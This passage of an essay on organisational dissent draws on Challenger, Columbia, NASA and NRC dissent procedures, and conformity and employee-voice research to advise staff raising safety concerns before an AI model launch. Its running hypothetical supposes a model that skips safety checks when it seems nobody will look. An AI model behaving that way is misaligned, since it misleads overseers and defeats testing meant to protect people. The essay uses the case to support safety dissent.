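Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, rejected the argument. He objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing rules. He also said the new rule might keep the shuttle from flying until April. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled at the recommendation but would not launch against it.

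Thiokol's managers then asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson tried again with photographs and a sketch, and stopped when they saw they weren't persuading the managers. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund, Mason and two other managers decided to recommend the launch. According to Boisjoly, no engineer in the room had spoken in favour of it. When the call resumed, a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered.

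The officials who made the final decision never heard about the dispute. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's boss, chose not to pass it on. Mulloy phoned the shuttle programme manager that night about the booster recovery ships but did not mention the O-rings, because he considered that question settled at his own level. The launch director later testified that he would not have launched if he had known of the 53°F limit.

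### How the burden of proof moved

During the break, Thiokol's managers found one reassuring argument, that a ring had sealed in earlier tests even after engineers cut a large piece out of it. But Lund gave the commission a different reason for changing his mind. He said Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and Thiokol could not prove it.

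No shuttle had flown with its O-rings below 53°F, so nobody could show whether the joint would hold near freezing. On this evidence, the shuttle would stay on the ground if Thiokol had to show that the launch was safe, but would fly if Thiokol had to show that it was unsafe.

Some people on the call did not think the burden of proof had shifted. Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) quote another Thiokol engineer, Brian Russell, who thought the call was very much like an ordinary readiness review. Lund's testimony carries more weight because he was the one who changed his vote, though it also gave him a more sympathetic reason for doing so than pleasing a customer. He said he recognised the shift only several days later. Nobody had announced a new rule, so people had no chance to object to one. Before presenting any data in a similar meeting, a dissenter might do well to ask what the group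 will do if the data are inconclusive.

Because Hardy would not overrule Thiokol, the contractor had something close to Kelsey's authority to withhold approval. But Thiokol's managers held that authority, not the engineers who understood the joint. The commission concluded that the managers reversed their position to accommodate a major customer.

### The missing flights

The data contained better evidence against the launch, but nobody had put it together. The managers compared the temperatures only of flights with O-ring damage, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. When the Presidential Commission added the flights without damage, the data showed that damage was more common at low temperatures.

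| Temperature of the joint | Flights with O-ring damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 |

The managers had in effect seen only the middle column, where four cold flights and three warm ones give little evidence that temperature mattered. The last column shows that every cold flight came back damaged, while most warm flights did not. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones only about one time in 300. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the commission chose the temperature separating cold flights from warm ones after seeing the data.

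A University of Waterloo teaching text uses the case to illustrate the danger of judging a trend from part of the data. It draws on a 1989 article by Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, who fitted a statistical model to the earlier launches. They estimated that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, and that waiting until it was 60°F would have cut the chance to around 2%. The 13% estimate is uncertain because it extends the trend to more than 20 degrees below the temperature of any previous flight.

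Edward Tufte, an expert on displaying data, blamed the engineers. In his book *Visual Explanations*, he argued that they had all the information they needed and that one clear graph of damage against temperature would have stopped the launch.

Robison and colleagues reply that Tufte misjudged what the engineers knew. The engineers did not have the temperatures for all the earlier launches, although they had tried to get them. Tufte's graph also shows a score for total damage to the rings, whereas the engineers were worried about blow-by, the hot gas that gets past a ring before it seals. A ring that never seals may let gas burn through the side of the rocket, while one that seals and then erodes a little may still hold back the gas. The graph also mixes air temperatures with ring temperatures, which can differ a lot. Before the January 1985 launch, the air had warmed to 64°F while the rings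 were still at 53°F.

Boisjoly was defending his own conduct here, but he seems right that a few engineers with an afternoon to prepare could not use data they didn't have. Thiokol and NASA are harder to excuse. They had a year after the first cold launch to match temperatures to damage, and the commission found that they never did. The graph might not have been enough anyway, because four ground test firings at 47°F to 50°F had gone well, and Mulloy could cite tests in which a ring sealed at 30°F, though not in a real joint.

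The researcher with eleven records of a model skipping a safety check has the same problem as the managers who looked only at damaged flights. She also needs records of the runs in which the model performed the check, including their conditions, so that she can compare the two groups. If the company doesn't keep logs of uneventful runs, she can't make that comparison in the two weeks before a launch.

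### Rocha's request for images

Seventeen years later, a large piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day, but no camera had recorded it clearly. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision-making during the flight* reconstructs what happened over the following week.

Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, co-chaired the team that assessed the damage. The team used a computer model called Crater, which engineers had calibrated on fragments of about three cubic inches. The foam was roughly 400 times larger. The model predicted damage deeper than the heat-resistant tiles were thick, but the engineers discounted this because Crater usually overestimated damage. For a better estimate, they needed to know exactly where the foam had hit.

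On Sunday 19 January Rocha emailed a manager to ask whether the crew would inspect the wing, and got no answer. On Tuesday his team agreed to seek pictures from outside NASA, and he wrote to his managers, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" He sent the request through the engineering department rather than the mission's chain of command. Partly for this reason, shuttle managers saw the pictures as something engineers wanted rather than something the mission needed.

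Two other requests were in progress at the same time, and by Wednesday morning the military had begun planning to take pictures. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, tried to find out who had a "requirement" for them. She asked several managers, who said they had none, but she never asked Rocha's team. NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it.

The team heard that managers would seek images only if there was a "mandatory need", and its members did not know what that meant. They wanted images to find out how bad the damage was, but to get them they had to show that the damage was bad. The Thiokol engineers had at least presented their case before someone asked them for proof, while the demand for proof kept this team from getting the images that might have supplied it.

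That afternoon Rocha drafted an email calling the decision wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". In it he cited the NASA posters that read, "If it's not safe, say so." He told the board that he never sent it because he did not want to jump the chain of command. The Los Angeles Times (2003) reported that he had addressed the draft to more than a dozen officials and that, according to NASA, he gave a printout to a supervisor. The board describes the person who received the printout as a colleague.

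The next day a mission operations official offered to try to get the images through another channel. Rocha declined because he thought the managers would refuse again unless he had definitive data. On Friday his team presented its analysis to a packed room. The engineers had found no threat to the flight but stressed how uncertain that finding was. An hour later a manager summarised the findings to Ham's team without the charts, and nobody asked a technical question.

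Ham's other stated reason for not pursuing the images was that nothing could be done about any damage. NASA later studied a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis and judged that it would have been risky but feasible if managers had recognised the damage within the first few days. Managers had assumed that nothing could be done. They had also assumed that the military's pictures would be too poor to help, though nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know how good the pictures could be.

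### Normalization of deviance

A simple explanation of both accidents is that managers knew about the danger and hid it. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Challenger commission believed that managers knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous and failed to tell their superiors.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan offers another explanation, the "normalization of deviance". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board uses the phrase for the gradual acceptance of events that are not supposed to happen. NASA's original design rules did not allow the tank to shed any foam, but debris hit the shuttle on every flight and the shuttle kept returning. After 113 missions, staff had come to treat foam loss mainly as a repair job between flights. When a large piece came off in October 2002, NASA for the first time did not record foam loss from that part of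 the tank as an in-flight anomaly.

O-ring damage had become normal in a similar way. After the first serious erosion, engineers worked out how much of a ring could erode before it failed to seal, and then treated any damage within that limit as acceptable. Marshall placed a formal constraint on launches in July 1985, and Mulloy waived it for every flight up to and including Challenger. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared the reasoning to Russian roulette. A shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of being lost on each flight would still complete 24 flights in a row about 8% of the time, so a run of that length is weak evidence against a risk of one in a hundred.

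Someone who suppresses a warning knows that it may be right and stops others from hearing it. Under normalization, people discuss the problem openly, write it down and sincerely conclude that it is acceptable. Ham's emails fit normalization better than suppression. She called the argument for flying after the previous foam loss "lousy", and her colleagues told her plainly that foam could destroy a shuttle, but she was thinking mainly about whether the next flight could go ahead.

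Suppression and normalization can occur together. The commission found that Marshall tended to contain serious problems rather than report them upwards. A dissenter still needs to know which is happening, because confidential channels and protection from retaliation help against suppression but do little against normalization, when everyone has already heard the concern. A written limit set before the first exception helps more against normalization, if someone outside the project has to approve any change to it. An AI company might set such a limit, before testing begins, on how often a model may skip a check.

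### NASA's dissent process

After Columbia, NASA gave this job to what it calls technical authorities. These are engineers, safety officials and medical staff who are responsible for technical standards and can veto exceptions to them. The project they oversee does not fund them, so a project manager cannot punish them by cutting their budget.

NASA also adopted a formal dissent process. Someone who disagrees with a decision can accept it, disagree but support it, or file a dissent. In a dissent, both sides write a joint document listing the facts they agree on, their positions and reasons, and what each recommends. They present it together to the next level of management. If they still disagree, they can take it higher, as far as the NASA administrator. Under this procedure, if one of the engineers had filed a dissent, Reinartz could not have kept the O-ring dispute to himself.

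Bryan O'Connor, NASA's safety chief, had deferred to the shuttle managers over the images of Columbia. But before a shuttle launch in July 2006, he and the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, formally recorded that they opposed launching because of the risk from foam. The administrator, Michael Griffin, heard them out and decided to launch. They did not take their objection further because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. It returned safely, which doesn't prove that Griffin was right, but he at least knew about the objection when he took the risk.

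### The NRC's programme for differing opinions

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, has a more elaborate procedure called the Differing Professional Opinion programme. Staff are expected to try informal discussion first. If that fails, it works as follows:

1. The employee submits a written statement of the agency's position, why it is wrong and what could happen if the agency keeps to it.
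2. A senior manager appoints a panel, usually of three people who did not work on the disputed decision. The employee can propose candidates for one of the places.
3. The panel interviews the employee, examines the evidence and writes a report.
4. The manager issues a written decision with reasons.
5. The employee can appeal, usually to the agency's top staff official.

In 2013 Michael Peck, who had been the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the programme to argue that the plant should be shut until its owner showed that it could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. New research had identified faults that he thought could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for. The panel disagreed, and he lost his appeal in 2014. The dispute was partly about the burden of proof, as at Thiokol, but Peck received a written answer from people who had not made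 the original decision, and the public could later read it.

In 2016, seven engineers at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission petitioned their own agency as members of the public over an electrical weakness in nearly all US reactors. Such petitions require a public response, which the engineers may have thought would get them further than another internal review.

### What an AI company could copy

Most of these procedures don't depend on the government. An AI company could require both sides of a safety dispute to write down the facts they agree on, let the dissenter nominate a reviewer, and explain its decision in writing before the launch. It could also let the dissenter present the evidence directly to whoever makes the final decision. On both shuttle flights, a manager summarised the engineers' work for other managers and left out the uncertainty.

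The NRC's timetable would need to change, since a panel that takes months can't help when a model launches in two weeks. A company could appoint reviewers in advance and give them a few days. It should also ask engineers individually, because people who had spent the evening objecting stayed silent when a general question was put to the whole telephone conference at 11 p.m.

Independence is harder for an AI company to copy. The NRC's managers may dislike a dissent about Diablo Canyon, but they don't earn money from the plant's electricity. At an AI company, the executive who hears the final appeal will usually also be responsible for revenue. The company can give its safety reviewers a separate budget, but the same executives can take it away the next year. NASA and the NRC, by contrast, answer to Congress. Public agencies also have to release many of their records, while a company can keep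 a dissent confidential indefinitely.

Outside investigators with legal powers also matter. According to the Online Ethics Center, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told the Challenger commission about the telephone conference. The commission could then question everyone who had taken part. On the night of the conference, McDonald had told Marshall's managers that he would not want to be the one explaining the launch to a board of inquiry. An executive at an AI company has less reason to worry about having to explain a decision to investigators unless a regulator, a court or a contract with an outside assessor gives someone the right to see the records.

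## Experiments on dissenting minorities and speaking up

Experimenters can vary one factor at a time, such as how many allies a dissenter has or how the dissenter objects. That isn't possible with a historical case like the engineers' objections the night before the Challenger launch. However, the experiments mostly use students and trivial questions.

### One ally against a unanimous group

In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, the psychologist Solomon Asch (1955) described an experiment in which seven to nine male students in a classroom said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. All but one were following Asch's instructions and gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 trials. The real participant answered near the end, after hearing most of the others.

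People comparing the lengths of lines make mistakes less than 1% of the time when they judge alone. Asch tested 123 students in groups where everyone else gave the same wrong answer, and the students agreed with it 36.8% of the time, although about a quarter of them never did. Students erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, but fifteen opponents had no more effect than three.

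Asch then gave the student a partner who answered correctly, and errors fell to about a quarter of their former rate. When the partner instead chose a line that was further off than the majority's, students' errors still fell to 9%. A partner who was wrong but closer to the truth than the majority helped less, reducing the majority's effect by about a third.

In another version, the partner answered correctly for six trials and then joined the majority. After that, students gave in about as often as those who had never had a partner. When the partner instead left the room, supposedly for an appointment with the dean, students' errors rose less. So a dissenter at an AI company may be more likely to give in when a co-signer publicly changes sides than when one resigns.

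These experiments tested whether a dissenter holds out. They couldn't test whether anybody listens, because the rest of the group was following a script and could not change its mind. With an ally, the researcher with eleven records probably still wouldn't persuade the launch meeting, but she would be more likely to maintain her objection to the end.

The basic effect has held up well. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment in Bern with 210 people, though without the ally. Participants gave the wrong answer 33% of the time, or 25% when they earned a franc for each correct one. Franzen and Mader also asked about political opinions, which can't be checked by measurement. When the rest of the group said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants agreed, compared with 29% when the group said the opposite.

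Paying people to be accurate may not always reduce conformity. Franzen and Mader describe an earlier experiment with 90 people, in which a reward for accuracy halved conformity when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. The experiment was small and the wider evidence on payment is conflicting, but the result is plausible because someone who badly wants to be right about a question they can't settle may trust the group more.

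### Consistent minorities

Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux (1969) reversed Asch's experiment by planting a minority instead of a majority. *Minority Influence* (Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, 2016) describes how groups of six looked at blue slides of varying brightness. Each group had four real participants and two confederates, who secretly worked for the experimenters. The confederates called every slide green in the consistent version, and called two thirds of the slides green and the rest blue in the inconsistent version. According to tutor2u, a revision site, the participants were 172 women and each group saw 36 slides.

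In 1976 Moscovici and Lage repeated the experiment and added groups of four confederates and two real participants. The table shows how often the real participants called a slide green.

| | 1969 | 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| No confederates | 0.25% | 1.22% |
| Two inconsistent confederates | 1.25% | 0.75% |
| Two consistent confederates | 8.42% | 10.07% |
| Four inconsistent confederates | not tested | 12.07% |
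| Four consistent confederates | not tested | 40.16% |

Minorities had a little influence when they were consistent and none when they were not. An 8.42% share is about three slides out of 36. Even an inconsistent majority drew slightly more answers than a consistent minority, so consistency does little to make up for being outnumbered.

A dissenter can also be consistent without always saying the same thing. In a 1974 experiment that Butera and colleagues describe, some confederates called every slide green, while others said "green" to bright slides and "green-blue" to dim ones, or the reverse. Those who followed a pattern seemed more confident and drew more "green" answers from participants than those who always said "green". The researcher could do something similar by announcing beforehand which test results would worry her more and which less, and then sticking to that when the results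 arrive.

The psychologist Gabriel Mugny tested the effect of tone by giving people texts from minority groups, such as environmentalists and antimilitarists, that took equally consistent positions. In some texts the group was "absolutely" in favour of an extreme position on every theme, while in others it was only "rather" in favour of some of these positions. The milder texts generally won more open agreement. In a few studies, a rigid, dogmatic minority pushed people away from its position.

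Mugny also found a condition under which minorities lost all their influence. In an experiment like Asch's, he told some participants that the task involved optical illusions and let them check with a ruler that lines which looked different were the same length. This gave them a reason somebody might be wrong, and they applied it to the minority. A manager who hears about eleven strange records could similarly blame a logging fault or an overanxious researcher. The researcher would do well to rule out the logging fault before presenting anything.

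### Influence that people don't admit

A dissenter may change people's opinions without seeing any sign of it. In 1994 Wendy Wood and colleagues combined the results of 97 experiments on minority influence. Wood, Pool and colleagues (1996), in *Self-Definition, Defensive Processing, and Influence*, summarise what they found on three kinds of measure:

- Direct and public: people state their opinion on the disputed issue in front of the minority.
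- Direct and private: they state it where the minority can't see.
- Indirect: they answer a related question without noticing the connection. If the minority argued that corporations are mainly to blame for pollution, the experimenter might ask whether individuals are.

Minorities won small to moderate agreement on both direct measures and significantly more on the indirect ones. Majorities won more agreement than minorities on the direct measures, but the two won equal agreement on the indirect ones.

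People agreed with the minority about as much on direct measures in private as in public, which suggests they weren't simply hiding their agreement from others. Wood and colleagues think people don't want to side with a deviant group even in their own eyes. The gap between direct and indirect agreement appeared when the minority was an unusual social group, such as a feminist group that organised night marches. It disappeared when the experimenter described the minority only as, say, the 18% of the population who held a view. In a further experiment, people who defined themselves partly by not belonging to a disliked group moved away from their own opinion when they learned that the group shared it.

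So silence after a dissenter's warning is only weak evidence that the warning failed. An anonymous poll might not reveal hidden agreement either, because a poll is a direct question. The dissenter might learn more by watching related decisions. For instance, a research lead who dismisses the eleven records may, a month later, ask for longer tests on the next model without mentioning her.

This reasoning is dangerous because a dissenter who has persuaded nobody also meets silence, and she could go on mistaking it for hidden agreement. Even real hidden agreement won't delay a launch. She can use the finding by asking for something people can grant without siding with her, much as doctors washed their hands in chlorine while rejecting Semmelweis's theory. The finding also gives her a reason to present the concern as a result several people have checked, rather than as the view of a faction others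 already find tiresome.

Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) made a bolder claim about hidden influence. They reported that when a minority called blue slides green, the afterimage that people saw once the slide had gone changed colour, as if they had begun to see green. Butera and colleagues describe several attempts to repeat this. In some, a majority had the same effect, and the most likely explanation is that any strange answer makes people look harder at the slide. People's opinions do shift on indirect questions, but there is little reason to think that dissenters change what others see.

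### Sincere critics and appointed ones

Some groups try to get the benefits of dissent by asking a member to play devil's advocate. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, tested whether this works and described her experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

In the first, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed by computer how much an injured person should receive. Every participant favoured a sum below $150,000. The messages each participant read were scripted, and in them two of the other three members agreed with the participant. In one version the last member agreed too. In another, she sincerely favoured a high sum. In a third, she made exactly the same arguments because the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate.

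People who faced the sincere dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who faced the devil's advocate mostly came up with more reasons for the view they already held.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) then compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. The group knew that one advocate believed her arguments and that another did not, but didn't know what the third believed. After discussing a management problem for eight rounds, participants listed as many solutions as they could. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter produced more solutions and more creative ones. None of the devil's advocates made a significant difference, even the one who believed her arguments.

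The "sincere" dissenter was also an accomplice typing from a script, so the experiments show the effect of appearing to disagree by choice, which differs a little from sincerity. Nemeth suggests that someone playing a role shows no courage, and that the others can't hope to persuade them.

An AI company that assigns a critic to each launch meeting may therefore leave everyone more confident in the plan, and it might not help to choose someone who really has doubts. The company would probably do better to find out who already disagrees and let them speak for themselves. A team that attacks the model to find its flaws is different, because a failed test is evidence whatever the tester believes. Nemeth's experiments compared ways of presenting an argument, without introducing new data.

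Devil's advocates also seem to be useful in some cases. In an experiment on repeated investment decisions, they made three-person groups less likely to stick with a failing choice when the members had disagreed from the start. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth told Schlitz about an investment firm whose staff spend several days writing a memo against each purchase they have decided on, then defend it under questioning. She called this about the closest a group can get to real dissent without a dissenter, but it is an example rather than a tested method.

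Dissent may improve a group's thinking without changing its decision. In the same interview, Nemeth said that the majority on a jury's first ballot predicts the verdict almost 90% of the time. *The Role of the Dissenting Voter on Jury Deliberation Online* (Cohen and Berryessa, 2026) describes seven mock juries held by video call. Each had five students and a trained confederate, who argued for reasonable doubt if the other five all agreed. She did so in six of the juries. The jurors discussed ambiguities in the evidence and other ways to read it, but all six participants who had initially favoured acquittal ended up voting guilty. The study was small and had no juries without a dissenter for comparison.

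### Whether a quarter of the group is enough

Dissenters sometimes cite 25% as the share of a group they need to change its norms. The figure comes from *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018). Participants in ten online groups of 20 to 30 people were repeatedly paired with different partners. Both partners looked at a picture of a face and typed a name for it, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name. The experimenters then added confederates who always used the same alternative name, and varied their share of the group from 15% to 35%.

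The confederates got most of the other participants to switch to the new name only when they made up at least about 25% of the group. In one case a single extra person made the difference, so a minority just below the threshold could look hopeless even though it was close to succeeding.

A safety decision differs from this game in at least two ways. First, no name for a face is more correct than another, so participants' only reason to resist a change was that others hadn't made it yet. Once enough of their partners used the new name, they earned more by using it too. A manager who doubts that a flaw is dangerous gets no such reward for agreeing with the people who think it is. Second, nobody was in charge of the group in the game. At an AI company, the chief executive can approve a launch even if 25% of the staff object, and one executive who changes her mind can stop it.

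In the theory behind the experiment, the figure also depends on how many past encounters people take into account. The game is probably a better guide to shared habits, such as whether engineers report skipped safety checks when they hand work to one another. Signing an open letter is a different problem, which sociologists study with models of how many others each person needs to see sign first.

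### Training people to speak up

The trial that comes closest to a real workplace is *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer, Kolbe and colleagues, 2016). It randomly assigned 71 practising anaesthetists in Boston to take a 50-minute workshop on speaking up either before or after a simulated operation. During the operation, actors playing a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist each gave them a reason to object. Those who had already taken the workshop did not speak up significantly more than those who hadn't.

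The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. If the workshop had raised the share of doctors who challenged the surgeon from 50% to 65%, a trial with about 35 people in each group would miss the difference roughly three times in four. But Raemer and colleagues can more or less rule out that an hour's training transforms how experienced doctors behave.

In the discussions afterwards, the anaesthetists often said they had held back because they were unsure whether there was a problem, respected the other person's experience or expected repercussions. They also mentioned stereotypes about other team members and knowing the person, although some said that knowing the person made it easier to speak up. The things they said helped included having a phrase ready and getting a second opinion.

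A workshop can teach people what to say, but it does much less about uncertainty or repercussions. The uncertainty is probably worse at an AI company. An anaesthetist who doubts a drug dose can look it up, but a researcher can't look up how often a model can skip a safety check before that becomes dangerous. A colleague she can consult the same afternoon and a few hours of computing time to rerun the model might help her more than a course on assertiveness. She would also need some assurance that she won't lose her job for speaking up. Training Bolsin to speak up would not have solved his problem in Bristol, because nobody there had to check what he said.

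### What changes when a launch is at stake

The experiments suggest that dissenters do better when they have an ally, keep to a consistent position and are clearly sincere. The evidence is strongest for having an ally, at least as a way to keep the dissenter from giving in. Moscovici's consistent minorities swayed only a few of the majority's answers. Sincere dissent improved the thinking of Nemeth's groups, but the experiments didn't show that it improved their decisions. These findings don't help a dissenter choose between a moral argument and a commercial one.

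Nearly all of these experiments also lacked the pressures that make dissent hard at an AI company. Asch's students risked about fifteen minutes of awkwardness, and the Swiss participants could gain at most ten francs by being right. Nobody owned shares whose value depended on the majority's answer, had a manager who would decide on their promotion, or faced a rival about to launch first. The anaesthetists came closest to such pressures because their professional pride was at stake, but the patient was simulated.

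When the stakes are real, people might conform more because disagreement could damage their careers, or they might check a warning more carefully because a mistake could hurt someone. An AI company could learn more about this than a university can. Before a randomly chosen set of launches, it could ask each engineer separately for objections, and before the others it could ask everyone together in the usual meeting. After a year or so, it could count how many objections each method produced and how many turned out to be right.

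## Studies of how managers respond to employees' concerns

Unlike the experiments, studies of ordinary workplaces involve bosses who actually decide people's pay and promotion. Most took place in hospitals, restaurants and offices, and many concern suggestions for running things better, so they are only a partial guide to a dispute about a dangerous model. They also cover people who never spoke up and so don't appear in the case histories.

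### Fear and futility

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* and found that most had at some point not told their boss about an issue that worried them.

Researchers distinguish two main reasons why employees stay silent. Some are afraid, weigh the risks and decide that silence is safer. Others would like to speak but expect nothing to change. *I feel I have no voice*, a study of hospital doctors in Ireland, describes both kinds of silence, along with a "deaf effect" in which an organisation neither hears calls for change nor acts on them.

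Employees may stay silent more often because speaking up seems futile than because they are afraid. Lean Blog's *Is Fear the Only Reason Employees Don’t Speak Up at Work?* (2015) cites a 2009 American survey in which 26% of respondents said they had withheld information about problems or ideas because speaking up seemed futile, and 20% because they feared the personal consequences. In one large multinational, futility was 1.8 times as common a reason as fear. But *Silence Among First-Line Managers in Eldercare and Their Continuous Improvement Work* reports a survey from the Covid-19 pandemic in which 37% of managers were silent out of fear more often than occasionally, compared with 32% out of resignation.

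Psych Safety's *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* describes how Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021) combined the results of 162 papers and then followed a group of employees for six months. How often people spoke up was only weakly related to how often they held back. The correlation was −0.15, so one accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other, and the same engineer may raise three concerns in a week and keep quiet about a fourth. How much people spoke up depended more on whether they thought it would have an effect, while how much they held back depended more on whether they felt safe.

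A company therefore needs both to promise not to punish dissenters and to show that it acted on earlier concerns, for instance by telling staff which ones it investigated and what it changed. The promise also has to be credible, because employees learn from what happens to their colleagues. In *Breaking the silence*, a study of workplace mistreatment, one employee said that nobody reports anything now, after a colleague who reported a supervisor for verbal abuse received a lower performance rating and missed a promotion.

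Setting up another reporting channel may not help much with concerns that would disturb the harmony of a group, as a warning two weeks before a launch would. Elizabeth Morrison's 2023 review covered 158 papers published between 2014 and 2021. According to Psych Safety's summary of the review, *Employee Voice and Silence*, one of those papers found that employees with more access to formal channels such as suggestion boxes used them for helpful ideas but still held back things that might disturb the group's harmony.

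### Beliefs that people rarely test

Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, looked at what people take for granted about speaking up. They began with interviews at a large corporation, where employees were reluctant to offer even suggestions meant to help the company. A survey then checked whether people elsewhere held the same beliefs. In two further studies, they developed questionnaires for five of the beliefs and showed that these helped to predict silence, over and above other known causes. The five beliefs are roughly as follows:

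- The boss is attached to the current way of doing things and will take criticism of it personally.
- You need solid data or a solution before you say anything.
- You shouldn't go over your boss's head.
- You shouldn't embarrass your boss in front of others.
- Speaking up will damage your career.

People who hold these beliefs don't necessarily feel afraid. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson's observation that speaking up can simply seem out of place. Rodney Rocha's reasons for not pressing harder for images of Columbia's wing match the beliefs about solid data and about going over the boss's head.

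Such beliefs are hard to correct because a person who stays silent never learns how the boss would have reacted. The belief about solid data is probably the most harmful at an AI company, where the evidence that would settle a concern often doesn't exist until somebody pays for the test. The researcher with eleven records could check this belief quite easily. Before describing the records, she could ask her lead how much evidence he would want before hearing about a possible problem this close to a launch.

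### What it costs to challenge a manager

*The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) compared challenging voice, which is meant to change accepted policies or practices, with supportive voice, which is meant to support or defend them. According to the Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication*, Burris first did a field study of 281 restaurants, collecting data from store managers and their supervisors on the kind of voice employees used and how well those employees were thought to perform. He then ran two experiments.

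Managers rated employees who challenged more as worse performers and endorsed their ideas less. The restaurant data alone could not show that challenging caused the low ratings, because weaker employees might have complained more or had more to complain about. The experiments make that explanation less likely, since an experimenter can vary how somebody speaks while keeping other things the same.

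Burris also found that the effect was partly explained by managers' perceptions of threat and loyalty, which worked in different ways. A manager may feel that a challenge threatens his plans or standing, and he may wonder whether the speaker is still loyal to him. Either reaction can count against the speaker before the manager has considered whether the challenge is correct.

*An identity threat perspective*, a 2023 study, indicates that employees' suggestions can make managers feel that their identity as leaders is under threat, and that some respond by mistreating the person who spoke. The risk was greater with managers who valued traditional relations between superiors and subordinates more.

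A researcher who wants to delay a launch can't use supportive voice, which Burris defines as defending what the organisation already does. But she can ask for the delay in a way that is less threatening and shows some loyalty. For example, she might tell her lead before she raises it at the launch meeting, and say that she wants the model to ship.

A dissenter may also believe she has given a clear warning when her manager barely noticed one. Stephen Bolsin's letter to the chief executive in Bristol may have failed in a similar way. In *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard* (2013), Burris, Detert and Romney compared how much employees thought they spoke up with how much their managers thought they did. Employees who rated themselves higher than their managers did had worse outcomes at work, and those who rated themselves lower had better ones. After a conversation about the eleven records, the researcher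 could send her lead two sentences saying what she thinks they agreed and ask him to correct any mistakes.

### How managers sell an issue to their own bosses

Issue selling offers more practical detail. Dutton, Ashford, O'Neill and Lawrence (2001) asked 42 middle managers at a non-profit hospital to describe times when somebody had tried to get top management to take up an issue, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Issue Selling in the Organization*. This produced 82 accounts, which covered failures as well as successes. The managers' accounts pointed to several things that mattered:

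- Packaging. Sellers chose how to present the issue, and tied it to goals that top managers already had.
- Involvement. They brought in other people, and thought about whom to bring in and when.
- Timing. They waited for a good moment or held back at a bad one.
- Preparation. They did their homework before they raised the issue.

All of these depended on knowing how the particular organisation worked. Suppose the researcher's lead has promised a large customer that the model can work overnight without supervision, but the model skips checks when it seems that nobody will look. If she knows about the promise, she can present the behaviour as a threat to it and involve the colleague who looks after the customer.

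The accounts record what managers believed had worked, which may differ from what did work. A manager whose proposal went through may credit her timing even if the chief executive had already decided to say yes. People also tend to blame failures on whatever they happened to do. And these managers could expect a meeting with their superiors, which a junior researcher can't always get.

People can get better at raising concerns if they have time. *Developing Issue-Selling Effectiveness over Time* followed members of a high-tech manufacturer over six years as they tried to get the company to consider the environment when it designed new manufacturing processes. Their approach changed markedly as they learned from earlier attempts and as their group slowly gained resources of its own. A permanent safety team at an AI company could do the same over several launches, learning, for example, which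 executives want a graph and which want to talk to the engineer. Somebody raising a concern for the first time lacks that experience and might do better to ask a colleague who has done it before.

### Moral language and business language

In *The money or the morals?*, Mayer, Ashford and colleagues (2019) compared the economic and moral language employees used when trying to interest management in social issues, such as protecting the environment or reducing poverty. Moral language was more influential, especially when employees framed the issue to fit the company's own values and mission.

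Slides by Mayer (2016) report results from five studies at an earlier stage of the research. Employees described the arguments they had used, and managers judged how effective the appeal had been, so employees did not rate their own appeals. The business case had no effect. The moral case sometimes helped, and it was most persuasive when it fitted the organisation's mission or values.

The final research consisted of a series of surveys and an experiment, according to Michigan Ross, the business school where two of the researchers work. The researchers think moral language works because managers expect to feel guilty if they do nothing, and so put resources into the issue. One of the researchers said in the American Psychological Association's *Advocating for social issues at work more likely to succeed linking morality* (2019) that many of the successful employees were fairly junior.

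AI companies that have published commitments to safety give their staff more moral language to quote back at them than most companies in other industries do, so these findings may help dissenters there. But a safety concern is more likely to sound like an accusation than the social issues in these studies. A manager who hears that the company should do more about poverty usually hasn't done anything wrong. If he hears that his launch endangers people, he may feel accused, and Burris's results suggest that he would then think about the accuser instead of the danger. Anticipated guilt, unlike blame, is also about something the manager can still prevent. So it is probably safer to write "we said we would test this before release, and we still can" than "you have broken our promise".

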